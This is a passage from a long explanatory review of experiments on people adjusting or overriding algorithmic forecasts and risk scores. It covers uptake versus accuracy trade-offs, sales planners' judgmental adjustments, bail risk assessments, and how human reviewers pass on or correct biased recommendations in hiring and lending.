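Study 3 provides values for the errors. In its second round, after people had seen their first results and chosen how to continue, those who used only their own forecasts missed by 24.50 percentiles on average. Those who used the model alone missed by 18.20, those who adjusted it by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.90, and those who changed it freely missed by 20.25. For uptake, Study 2 gives 47% for the fixed model and 70% for the adjustable ones taken together. The break-even error is then

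24.50 − (0.47 ÷ 0.70) × (24.50 − 18.20) ≈ 20.3 percentiles

| Arrangement | Uptake | Average error of those who use the model | Average error over everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 47% | 18.20 | 21.5 |
| Changes of up to 10 percentiles | 70% | 17.90 | 19.9 |
| Free changes | 70% | 20.25 | 21.5 |

Letting people make limited changes to an algorithm's output reduces the overall error by about 1.7 percentiles. If they can change the output freely, the error stays almost unchanged, because their changes cancel the benefit of wider use of the algorithm.

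These figures are rough because they combine two experiments that offered people different choices. Nobody in Study 2 could choose a model with free changes, so the 70% in the last row is an assumption. The errors were also measured in people who had chosen their own method. If those who refused the model were less careful than average, a typical person working alone would miss by less than 24.50, and using the model would reduce error by less. If h were 24, the break-even error would fall to 20.1, and free changes would do slightly more harm than good.

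The table also shows a slightly lower error with limited changes (17.90) than with the model alone (18.20), a difference that could easily be chance (p = .331). People who used the model alone changed nothing, so their 18.20 is the model's error on the students they were forecasting, compared with its usual error of 17.5.

The share-price experiment by Gubaydullina and colleagues allows the same calculation with data from a single study. Its uptake and error figures give a break-even error of about €15.20. The students who could move each forecast by up to €5 missed by €13.52, well below that, so control helped there.

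The more reluctant staff are to use a fixed model, the more harm from their changes an organization can tolerate. Letting staff adjust the model is worthwhile as long as their changes remove less than 1 − u₀ ÷ u₁ of its advantage, where u₀ is the share of staff who would use a fixed model and u₁ is the share who would use an adjustable one. This limit is about a third with the uptake from Study 2 and 58% with the uptake from Study 1, where few people accepted the fixed model. If 90% of staff would use a fixed model and 95% an adjustable one, the limit is only 5%.

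### When everyone has to use the model

The first round of Study 3 is a better test of what the changes themselves do, because the experimenters randomly assigned who could make them. Everyone had to use the model, so letting people change its forecasts could not make them more likely to use it. People who could change the forecasts freely made larger errors than people who could change nothing (p = .021). The difference was about a fifth of a standard deviation and cost them roughly a cent of their bonus. People who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as those who could change nothing (p = .531).

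In the second round, the people who had been unable to change anything in the first were randomly split in half. One half could choose a model that allowed limited changes, and the other half could choose one that allowed free changes. The half offered limited changes forecast more accurately (p = .007), counting everyone in it whatever they chose. Across the whole experiment, people who chose limited changes moved the model's forecasts by 5.04 percentiles on average, compared with 7.67 for people who chose free changes. Dietvorst and colleagues attribute the difference in accuracy to the smaller adjustments.

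Sele and Chugunova also measured the effect of letting people change estimates freely, in an online experiment with 292 people, about half of them students at ETH Zurich, a technical university. Participants forecast the math scores of 20 American students. Before each block of five students, they chose whether to receive estimates from the statistical model or from an earlier participant. The researchers told participants that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected the estimates so that the two sources never differed by more than 2 percentiles for a student.

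For 108 of the participants, the estimate they received became their forecast. The other 184 could change it by any amount. The answer box already contained the estimate, so accepting it took no effort, but they changed 63% of the estimates. The average change over all forecasts was 6.9 percentiles.

People chose the model over the human 66% of the time when they could not make changes and 73% of the time when they could (p = .01). The average error rose from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles (p = .04). People who could make changes nevertheless rated their confidence in their forecasts higher, at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for the others.

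Higher uptake could not have improved accuracy in this experiment, as Sele and Chugunova acknowledge, because the alternative to the model was equally accurate. Since h equals m, the term u₀(h − m) is zero, and control helps only if people's changes improve the estimates. The experiment therefore measures the accuracy lost when people can change estimates freely, but not the gain from higher uptake that might outweigh that loss.

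People's changes added only 0.6 percentiles to the model's error here. Based on the figures from Studies 2 and 3, they could add about 2.1 before giving people control stopped being worthwhile. In Study 3, people who chose to make free changes missed by about 2 percentiles more than people who chose the model alone, but some of that gap may be due to differences between the people who chose each method. If 0.6 is closer to the true added error, even free changes would be worth allowing when they raise uptake as much as the adjustable models did in Study 2.

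### Why people did not catch the largest errors

A reviewer could make the average forecast slightly worse and still be useful by preventing the worst mistakes. Sele and Chugunova tested this by looking separately at the quarter of estimates with the largest errors, which missed by at least 26 percentiles. People changed 60% of these and 64% of the others (p = .02). Their changes averaged 9.6 percentiles for the large errors and 11.3 for the smaller ones (p < .001). Sele and Chugunova conclude that the reviewers did not work as an "emergency brake."

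Participants had almost no way of recognizing a large error, because they saw only nine facts about each student and the model makes large errors when a student does much better or worse than those facts suggest. This explains why participants did not correct large errors more often than small ones, but not why they corrected them less often. Part of the reason may be that they were less likely to change very high or very low estimates, some of which may have been badly wrong.

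Chance in the choice of students could also explain why people corrected large errors less well than small ones. Every participant saw the same 20 students, so the large errors came from only about five of them. If those five profiles happened to look unremarkable, people would have left the estimates for those students alone regardless of the size of the error. The experiment shows fairly well that people without extra information don't catch large errors, but a test with many more students would be needed to show that they are worse at correcting large errors than small ones.

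The experiment also provides some evidence that people correct a source no better when they have chosen it. In 40% of cases, people who could make changes received estimates from the source they had not chosen. Their changes were about as large and as accurate as those of people who got their choice.

### Changes without new information

Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared formulas with human judgment, gave a well-known example of when to overrule a model. A formula may predict very well whether someone will go to the cinema, but anyone who knows that the person has just broken a leg can predict better. The equivalent for a sales forecaster might be a supply shortage or a planned promotion. If the model already includes that fact, a forecaster who adjusts for it counts it twice.

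In *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, Feddersen (2024) tested how people adjust forecasts without any such knowledge. About 230 people on Mechanical Turk, recruited for their experience or interest in management or sales, reviewed forecasts of daily sales for three Walmart food products over 14 days. They saw each product's past sales and the model's forecast, and could drag any day's forecast up or down. They earned up to a dollar per product for improving on the model and lost nothing for doing worse.

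Some participants saw only the forecast, and others also saw the trend, weekly pattern and other components that the model added together. A third group could redraw several of those components. The final forecasts had average errors 7%, 5% and 8% larger than the model's, respectively, and the differences between groups were not significant. The third group left the most forecasts unchanged, but the forecasts it did change varied most and included many of the worst. Redrawing a weekly pattern changes many days at once, so one mistake can spoil the whole forecast.

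Feddersen calls the experiment a worst case because the bonus encouraged participants to make changes they had no information to support. Even so, they improved the forecasts for some products, but only where the model had done worse than exponential smoothing, a simple method that averages past sales and gives recent ones more weight. For one product, the model's forecast was visibly too low on the chart, and people corrected it. A reviewer without private information may therefore be useful if the model sometimes makes errors that anyone can see, though errors in a forecast of a student's math score are not visible in this way.

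### Company planners who knew more than the model

Company forecasters usually have information that their software lacks. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts and their outcomes from four companies. In each company, software produced a first forecast from past sales, and planners could then change it. On average, their changes improved accuracy in three of the four.

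*Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), an earlier version of the research, describes the four companies as a retailer and three manufacturers, of drugs, food and household products. At regular meetings, staff from departments such as marketing, sales and production compared the software's forecast with promotional plans, weather forecasts, customer information and recent errors. The manufacturers changed between 61% and 92% of their monthly forecasts. The retailer changed 14% of its weekly forecasts in one group of products and 8% in another.

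A change improves a forecast if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice the size of the original error. If the software forecasts sales of 100 units and the company sells 120, raising the forecast to anything below 140 reduces the error. Lowering the forecast, or raising it above 140, increases it. The table shows how the planners' changes turned out. Errors are percentages of actual sales, averaged after removing the most extreme cases.

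| Planners' changes | Right direction, too small | Right direction, too large | Wrong direction | Average error before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 34% | 32% | 34% | 29% → 40% |
| Manufacturers, downward | 47% | 25% | 28% | 47% → 27% |
| Retailer, upward | 17% | 32% | 51% | 32% → 65% |
| Retailer, downward | 46% | 33% | 21% | 41% → 29% |

Downward changes greatly improved the forecasts, while upward changes increased the average error. Fildes and colleagues attribute the increase to planners' optimism about how much promotions and other good news would raise sales. Planners do not seem to have simply expected sales increases too early. If they had, one wrong upward change should rarely have followed another, but at the manufacturers, 43% of the upward changes made after a wrong one were also wrong.

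The manufacturers' upward changes were usually better than the averages suggest. The median error fell from 20% to 18%, so a typical upward change helped a little, but a minority of very bad ones raised the average. The retailer's upward changes raised both the average and the median error, and the median doubled.

The quality of the software matters too. At the retailer, a forecast that repeated the previous week's sales was more accurate than the software's forecast, whether or not planners had changed it. The planners' downward changes made the software's poor forecasts more accurate, but still less accurate than repeating the previous week's sales. Comparing the final forecast only with the software's would have made the planners look more useful than they were.

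### Large changes and small ones

In the company data, larger changes tended to improve accuracy more, and small ones often reduced it. At the manufacturers, larger upward changes went in the right direction 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller ones. The 2018 experiments found almost the reverse, with the most accurate forecasts coming from the groups that could make only small changes. The difference probably comes from what people knew. A planner who has just heard that a major customer is leaving has good reason to cut a forecast sharply, while one who takes a few units off may only be reacting to random movements in recent sales.

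A strict limit on the size of changes would therefore suit the math-score task but not these companies, where it would have allowed the small changes that often reduced accuracy and prevented the large ones that improved it most. A limit on upward changes alone would have fitted the evidence better, but it would have stopped a planner who knew about a successful promotion from acting on that knowledge.

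Another option is to make changes slightly harder without limiting their size. Feddersen reviews an experiment by Paul Goodwin in which forecasters had to request a change explicitly or give a reason for it. They made fewer harmful changes and kept the beneficial ones. However, Goodwin and other colleagues found in 2011 that overly restrictive designs led people to make larger and more harmful changes. Neither result shows how such rules affect people's willingness to use an adjustable model, which might fall if they had to justify each adjustment.

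Later evidence from companies is no more encouraging. *Judgmental Adjustments in Demand Planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2023) analyzed six datasets from different industries and found that only about half of the changed forecasts were more accurate than the originals. Downward changes again did better than upward ones. Some changes may not have been meant to improve accuracy. Feddersen notes that a manager may change a forecast to show that someone has reviewed it, or to satisfy colleagues in another department.

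### When overrides affect profit

A more accurate forecast is not always more profitable, because running out of stock and overstocking have different costs. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) measured profit directly in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*. A retailer of replacement car parts let its merchants override a data-driven tool's decisions, and the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

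The merchants' overrides increased profitability for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones. A growing product has a short sales history, so the tool has little data to learn from, and a merchant who follows the market may have better information. For an established product, the sales records probably already contain most of what the merchant knows. The retailer could have kept the benefit and avoided much of the loss by allowing overrides only for growing products.

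The result was better when merchants could change the algorithm's inputs. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a second field experiment, at a chain selling spare parts. Merchants could change the sales forecasts that an inventory algorithm used, and profitability was 4.92% higher on average than when the algorithm ran without human intervention. The experiment covered 17,476 products and 24 merchants, according to the paper's web appendix. Only 521 of the products were in the growth stage, so growing products alone are unlikely to account for the gain.

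One possible explanation is that the second arrangement used the merchants only for what they knew best. A merchant may be good at predicting how many brake pads customers will buy but worse than an algorithm at turning that forecast into stock levels. A merchant who changes the forecast still leaves the stock calculation to the algorithm, whereas overriding the final decision replaces both steps. But the two experiments did not directly compare these forms of control, and other differences between them could explain the results.

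Process control, which lets people choose a model's inputs, did little to increase use of the model among laboratory participants, who had no information to add. For people who do have such information, choosing the inputs may be the safer way to add it.

A company can also average managers' forecasts with a model's, without letting anyone change the model's forecast. In a 1990 study of five companies, which Feddersen reviews, Blattberg and Hoch found that combining the two improved accuracy, and that the managers' forecasts explained about a quarter of the variation the model had missed. Averaging uses what managers know and prevents them from overruling the model completely. But it also gives them less control over the final forecast, so people who would refuse to use a model they can't change might not accept averaging either.

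### Knowing when to follow the model

To improve on a model, people must have useful knowledge and recognize the cases in which it is better than the model's, which they tend to do poorly. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. When people were better than the AI, combining them tended to improve performance, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to reduce it. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks, while content-creation tasks had better results.

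That comparison sets a high standard, because an organization can't always use the better of the two alone. People who work with an AI system usually do better than people without one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, describes an experiment by Green and Chen in which laypeople who received an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the algorithm. When results follow this pattern, letting people adjust the algorithm's output improves overall accuracy if it persuades enough people to use the algorithm who would otherwise have worked alone, but reduces accuracy if everyone would have used the model anyway.

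These losses occur partly because people don't vary their reliance on the algorithm enough. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, summarizes work by Balakrishnan and colleagues in which people relied too much on an algorithm when their own insight was more valuable and too little when it was less valuable. A person who always moved halfway toward the algorithm's answer would make both errors. If the algorithm forecasts 60 for a student and the person estimates 80, they would answer 70. That is too high if the person has only a vague feeling about the student, and too low if they know the student won a mathematics prize that the algorithm has no record of.

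Training might help people judge when to follow the algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were no older than 25 and had attended university. Everyone had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then usually received advice, described as coming from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

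The main comparison covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public (p < .001). Kahn and colleagues estimate that, when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, allowing for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

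It is less clear that military training caused the difference. The researchers surveyed the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. The cadets were also better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of the aircraft in practice. The public identified 52%, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to take advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but these came from only five aircraft and so measured skill imprecisely.

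Cadets also paid more attention to how reliable the advice was supposed to be. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the source had "undergone extensive testing" and in 4.6% when it was still in testing, while the public responded almost equally to both. This habit would be useful at work, but it could not improve their accuracy in the experiment, because sources with more testing were no more likely to be right.

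Cadets and the public rejected correct advice from the AI at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of cases. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but they counted someone as following the advice only if that person switched answers to match it. The percentages appear to cover all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and AI advice in 44% of those rounds would give about 519 cases, close to the 516 reported. Many of the apparent rejections would then have come from people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch. Counting only the cases in which correct advice contradicted someone's first answer would show whether the cadets had also become better at accepting help.

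## Experiments in which people could correct an unfair system

People who adjust a model's answers can shift its errors from one group to another without changing its average accuracy. The model may also be unfair to begin with, and organizations often rely on human reviewers to correct that. To test whether reviewers do, an experimenter has to compare the gap between groups in the final decisions with the gap in the model's own answers. Suppose a model wrongly flags 15% of one group as risky and 5% of another, a gap of 10 points. If the gap is still 10 points after review, the reviewers have kept the model's bias. If it is 2 points, they have removed most of the bias, and if it is 14, they have added to it.

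### Risk scores for defendants

Many American courts use risk assessments, models that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. The judge sees the estimate but makes the decision. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested how 554 people on Mechanical Turk used such estimates.

Green and Chen built their model from the records of 47,141 defendants whom courts had released. It used each defendant's age, type of offense, and earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. It did not use race or gender, but participants saw both, as judges do. Each participant read about 25 real defendants and estimated each one's risk in steps of 10 percentage points. The model's estimate was visible to 304 of the participants, while the other 250 worked without it. Their bonus depended on a score for each prediction:

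score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was arrested or missed court and 0 if not. A prediction of 30% earns 0.91 if the outcome is 0 and 0.51 if it is 1.

| | People without the model | People with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| Wrongly flagged as high risk | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

The model helped people about equally with both races, closing 39% of the gap in wrongful flags between unaided people and the model for each. But people who saw the model's estimates still wrongly flagged 18.3% of Black defendants and 9.0% of white defendants. The model alone also wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, so people did not create all of this disparity. In the records, 33% of Black defendants and 26% of white defendants were arrested or missed court, so even a model whose estimates are accurate on average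 for each race will give more Black defendants high scores, including some who would not have been arrested or missed court.

People added some bias of their own. They raised the model's estimate for 30.0% of Black defendants and 22.0% of white defendants, and lowered it for 29.2% of Black defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. On average, their changes widened the difference in predicted risk between the races by 2.6 percentage points. This effect was small for any one defendant but always in the same direction. People's changes also tended to make the predictions less accurate.

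Race did not significantly predict these changes once Green and Chen controlled for the rest of the profile. Participants raised the estimates for defendants with more prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among Black defendants. The model had already included those facts, so participants were counting them twice.

Race did seem to matter directly to how far people followed the model upward. Green and Chen measured the model's influence for each defendant by comparing the average predictions of the two groups:

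influence = (prediction with the model − prediction without it) ÷ (model's estimate − prediction without it)

Influence here is the weight on advice from earlier experiments, calculated between groups of people. When the model's estimate was lower than people's own, its influence was about .6 for both Black and white defendants. When it was higher, its influence was .68 for Black defendants and .54 for white defendants (p = .02). The model raised predictions by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants, a difference that could be due to chance (p = .076).

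### Whether people could tell how accurate they were

To correct a model, people need some idea of when it is wrong, and the participants did not have one. Those who were more confident in their predictions had predicted slightly worse. Participants' ratings of the model's accuracy had no detectable relation to how well it had done on their 25 defendants, and their ratings of its fairness had no detectable relation to the difference between races in its wrongful flags. They could, however, tell fairly well how much the model had influenced them.

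Participants in that experiment never learned what the defendants went on to do, so they had little basis for judging accuracy. Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, tested whether more help would improve the results. In their study, 1,156 people predicted what 40 defendants would do, and 732 predicted whether 40 borrowers would fail to repay a loan. Some worked without a model, and some simply saw its estimate. Others saw the estimate already filled in as their answer, made their own prediction before seeing it, read which facts had raised or lowered it, or learned the true outcome after each case.

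None of these arrangements enabled people to judge their own accuracy or the model's. People were never more confident when they performed better, and in two of the loan groups they were less confident. Their ratings of the model were unrelated to its accuracy, except in three groups that rated it higher when it had done worse. People relied more on the model's better estimates only when they judged borrowers with the help of explanations, and the same explanations had the opposite effect in the defendants' cases. Forty yes-or-no outcomes are few for judging a model that predicts probabilities, but a court official may see even fewer.

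The arrangements did affect accuracy and bias. The table shows what share of the gap between unaided people and the model each arrangement closed. The last column shows the extra risk, in percentage points, that people's changes added for Black defendants relative to white ones. The loan records did not include race, so Green and Chen could measure racial bias only for defendants.

| What people saw | Gap in accuracy closed, defendants | Gap in accuracy closed, loans | Extra risk added for Black defendants |
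|---|---|---|---|
| The model's estimate | 46% | 68% | 2.3 |
| The estimate, after making their own prediction | 60% | 82% | 0.6 |
| The estimate, then the true outcome | 1% | 33% | 4.1 |

Telling people the outcomes did harm because each outcome either happened or didn't, and after the first case many people began to predict 0% or 100%. If a defendant's true risk is 30%, predicting 30% earns 0.79 on average, while predicting 0% earns 0.70. The shift toward extreme predictions also widened the racial difference.

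Making a prediction before seeing the model's worked best. It seems to have trained people, since even their first predictions were better than those of people who never saw a model. The remaining racial difference in how they changed their predictions was small enough to be due to chance (p = .053). The model's influence also became more even, and when its estimate was higher than the human prediction, the difference in influence between Black and white defendants fell from .38 to .07. That comparison is less secure, because Green and Chen measured influence from each person's own first prediction in this group and from other people's average predictions in the other groups. If someone's first prediction for a Black defendant was already too high, the measure would not count that as influence.

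### Seeing a wrong answer before or after judging

People might notice more of a model's mistakes if they decide for themselves before seeing its answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, using criminal cases in which the right answer was fairly obvious. They did not compare groups of defendants, but a reviewer who misses a system's errors will also miss those that fall mostly on one group.

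In the first experiment, 150 people in Spain read three cases. Each case had seven witness statements, which either all pointed to innocence or all pointed to guilt. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. It agreed with the witnesses in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half of the participants saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own verdict of high, medium or low probability. The other half gave their verdict first.

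In the third case, 66% of those who judged first gave the verdict the witnesses supported, compared with 37% of those who had already seen the wrong rating. Only 25 of the 150 endorsed that rating, so automation bias in the strict sense was rare. Many of the others seem to have chosen "medium," which let them disagree with the AI without trusting the witnesses.

Giving a verdict before seeing the rating helped people only until they saw it. When they then had to confirm or change their verdict, the share who were right fell from 66% to 43%, which was not reliably better than the 34% among people who saw the rating at the start. Someone who had read seven statements pointing to innocence and given a verdict of innocent could still back away from it after one contrary rating.

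In the second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, judged nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. The AI's rating was wrong in three of them. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, the average verdict was 18 among people who judged first and 28 among those who saw the AI's rating first. When the witnesses pointed to guilt and the AI to innocence, the averages were 80 for those who judged first and 71 for the others. Once people had seen the wrong ratings, only about 30% of each group got all three of these cases right.

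The AI's correct ratings helped less consistently. In the first experiment, 63% of people who saw the AI's rating first got both of the other cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged first. The second experiment found no reliable difference. Agudo and colleagues conclude that people should decide first and use the AI as a second opinion, with a third party settling disagreements.

Agudo and colleagues' results look less favorable to judging first than Green and Chen's, mainly because the two teams measured different things. Green and Chen averaged over all cases, and their model was better than the participants, so moving toward its answers usually helped. Agudo and colleagues looked separately at the cases in which the system was wrong, where any movement toward its answer did harm. A reviewer meant to correct unfair answers has to do well in those cases.

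### Professionals overseeing a fair and an unfair system

The participants in these experiments were laypeople, but the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, ran an experiment with 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

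The applicants were 528 real people who had done two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and chose how much to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. Each profile gave the applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence, which the experimenters called an interview score. The professionals earned more if the person they picked had solved more sums or repaid more of the loan.

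About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third received grades from a system that used all six facts and strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest received grades from a system that ignored gender and nationality. The instructions told people which system they had, and warned those whose system favored men and Germans that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

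The warning made no detectable difference to how closely people followed the advice. They were as likely to follow the unfair system as the fair one, and afterward rated the two as equally fair. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, people picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if they had ignored the grades.

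Even so, the advice changed whom they picked. Professionals without a system favored women over men and Germans over Italians. The preference for women disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the unfair one. The fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), is less consistent about this last result. Its summary describes a new bias against women, while its main analysis describes only a smaller bias against men. It also finds that the reversal was clearest among male professionals, which may explain the difference.

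The results for nationality were different. Italian professionals had shown no preference between Italians and Germans when working alone, but they picked fewer Italians when the unfair system graded Italians lower. German professionals already favored Germans, and the fair system did not change that. Even when a system leaves out nationality, the reviewer can still read it in the profile.

Before the task, the professionals had said which kinds of applicant they preferred, and those who preferred women or Italians picked more of them. The systems moved everyone's choices somewhat, but this link between preferences and choices was about as strong with either system as with none.

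The EU Policy Lab (2025), the unit that ran the experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The first half of this is well supported, since people passed on some of the unfair system's bias even after a plain warning. But because they followed the advice so little, most of the system's strong preference for men probably never reached the final choices. They weakened the bias by paying little attention to the system, and lost its useful predictions in the same way. Lenders with the unfair system received 109.8 units back on average, about the same as lenders with no system, and would have received 119.8 by always following it. (That figure may be too high, since the researchers had no separate group of applicants on which to test the system.)

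Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest why oversight at work might be even weaker. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer with that attitude would be unlikely to overrule a system whose bias matched the company's preferences. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation.

### Biased recommendations for equally good candidates

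People followed a biased system much more closely when they had little other information. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people screen candidates for 16 occupations, half of them well paid, such as construction manager, and half poorly paid, such as housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three people to interview. All the candidates were men, and their names and student and cultural groups indicated whether they were white, Black, Asian or Hispanic. Each participant compared white candidates with candidates from one of the other three backgrounds. The researchers had tested the work histories beforehand to make sure they were about equally good.

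Wilson and colleagues simulated the recommendations, which let them set the bias exactly. Some participants saw moderate bias copied from real language models, which had favored the white candidates in 61% to 84% of cases, depending on the job and the other group. In the severe version, the system recommended only white candidates for the well-paid jobs and only the other candidates for the poorly paid ones. Other versions reversed both patterns, so that the bias went against common stereotypes.

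People chose white and other candidates at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the recommendations were biased, people favored the same group as the system, whether or not this matched a stereotype. Their choices closely matched the system's when its bias was moderate. When its bias was severe, they were slightly less biased than the system, picking its preferred candidates about 90% of the time, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

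These participants began with no measurable racial preference and ended up with the system's. In the defendants' cases, by contrast, people moved the model's answers against one race. The result also differs sharply from the 55% in the Joint Research Centre experiment, probably in large part because of the candidates. The European applicants differed in education, income and interview score, so the professionals had other reasons to choose between them. Wilson and colleagues' candidates were about equally good, so following the system did not mean choosing a worse candidate, and a recommendation could decide an otherwise even choice.

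Unfairness is also hard to see when two men are equally qualified, because recommending either of them is reasonable. The bias lies in how often the system recommends the white candidate, which someone filling a single vacancy can't observe. A participant who saw only white candidates recommended might have become suspicious, but one who saw a single round from a moderately biased system had almost no evidence of bias.

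The effect was weaker for some participants. Half of them took an implicit association test before the screening. The test measures how quickly someone groups words or pictures, in this case ones representing race and social status, and companies use similar tests in training on unconscious bias. Taking it first raised the selection of candidates who went against the job's stereotype by 13%. The test may have worked as a reminder of bias, because people's scores did not predict how they responded to the recommendations. People who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were also less affected by them, but the bias still influenced their choices in some conditions.

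### Changing the model instead of its answers

A reviewer who changes one answer at a time can correct an unfair decision without seeing the pattern behind it. Nakao, Stumpf, Taka and colleagues work on tools that show people the pattern and let them change the model. Laypeople can use these tools to alter how much a fact counts or to mark decisions as unfair. This is process control, in the sense used earlier, with the aim of making the system fairer.

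A simple lending model shows how such a tool could work. Suppose it scores each applicant's savings and time at their current address from 0 to 10, and approves anyone who reaches 5:

score = 0.6 × savings + 0.4 × time at address

1. The user opens a decision. An applicant with 6 for savings and 2 for time at address gets 3.6 + 0.8 = 4.4, and the model refuses the loan.
2. The tool shows what each fact contributed, along with the model's record for different groups. It wrongly refuses 30 of 100 reliable borrowers in a neighborhood where people move often, and 10 of 100 in a more settled one.
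3. The user decides that time at address counts for too much, and changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. The applicant now gets 5.4 + 0.2 = 5.6 and the loan.
4. The tool applies the new weights to everyone. Another applicant, with 4 for savings and 8 for time at address, drops from 5.6 to 4.4 and loses the loan.
5. The tool recalculates the group figures. Say that the model now wrongly refuses 20 reliable borrowers in the first neighborhood and 18 in the second, and approves 31 of 100 people who will not repay, up from 20.

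In this invented case, the gap between the neighborhoods falls from 20 points to 2. Accuracy across all 300 people also falls, from 80% to 77%, as the model's mistakes rise from 60 to 69. Nearly half of the reduction in the gap comes from refusing additional reliable borrowers in the settled neighborhood. A user who saw only the gap might think the change was a clear success, so the tool also needs to show how many people are wrongly refused in each neighborhood.

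Marking decisions as unfair requires less understanding of the model. The user says that an applicant should have received the loan, and the tool trains the model again with that answer included. The difficulty is how much the user's answers should count. Training looks for the rule that makes this total as small as possible:

total = errors on past records + λ × errors on the user's answers

If a model is trained on 10,000 past records and 20 answers from a user, with λ set to 1, the answers make up 0.2% of the cases and will barely change the model. With λ set to 100, they count as much as 2,000 records, or a sixth of the total. The user's answers would then change the model, but so would any mistake or prejudice in them. Users may also disagree about what is unfair. One may object when the model treats two similar applicants differently, and another when it makes more errors in one neighborhood.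 A change that satisfies the second user can cause the model to treat other similar applicants differently.

The Joint Research Centre's two systems show how much worse a model can perform when it is made fairer, though the Centre's researchers made the change, not lay users. They first tried standard software for reducing bias, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at once, so they removed both attributes. The lending model's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 84.5% and the hiring model's from 91.3% to 84.5%. Professionals who always followed the fair lending system would have received 114.9 units back, compared with 119.8 from the unfair one. In practice, they followed neither system closely enough for the difference in quality to matter much, but the change did remove the gender bias from their choices.

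Changing a model affects every later case, so a poor change does more damage than a poor override. Someone who thinks earlier arrests should count for more, as Green and Chen's participants seemed to, would build the double counting into every future score. But an organization can test an altered model on past cases before using it and see how its errors differ between groups. It can check a reviewer's overrides only after people have received the decisions.

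## Overrides in courts and child welfare, and who benefits from them

A model can have the same error rate in two groups and still lead to unequal decisions if reviewers correct a larger share of its errors in one group. In an invented example, each group has 400 defendants who would not reoffend, and the model wrongly flags 100 of the 400 as high risk. Judges override 40% of these false flags in the first group and 20% in the second, which leaves 60 defendants wrongly flagged in the first group and 80 in the second.

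| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants who would not reoffend | 400 | 400 |
| The model's false flags | 100 (25%) | 100 (25%) |
| False flags that judges override | 40 | 20 |
| False flags that remain | 60 (15%) | 80 (20%) |

The judges have helped both groups, but they have created a gap of 5 percentage points that the model did not have. An auditor who tested only the model would find no disparity. Judges can also widen the gap by detaining people whom the model cleared. If they detained 15 of the 300 people whom the model had correctly cleared in the second group, and none in the first, they would wrongly treat 95 of the 400 people in the second group as high risk, or about 24%.

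Such a gap is hard to detect in a real court because nobody knows what a detained person would have done if released. One workaround is to compare people with the same score.

### Kentucky's bail recommendations

A judge who sets bail decides the conditions on which an arrested person can leave jail before trial. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied more than 130,000 bail decisions that Kentucky judges made between March 2011 and June 2013. For each defendant, a court officer filled in a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total, such as 7 for another pending case and 2 for earlier misdemeanor convictions. The officer then told the judge by phone whether the defendant was rated low risk (0 to 5 points), moderate risk (6 to 13) or high risk (14 or more).

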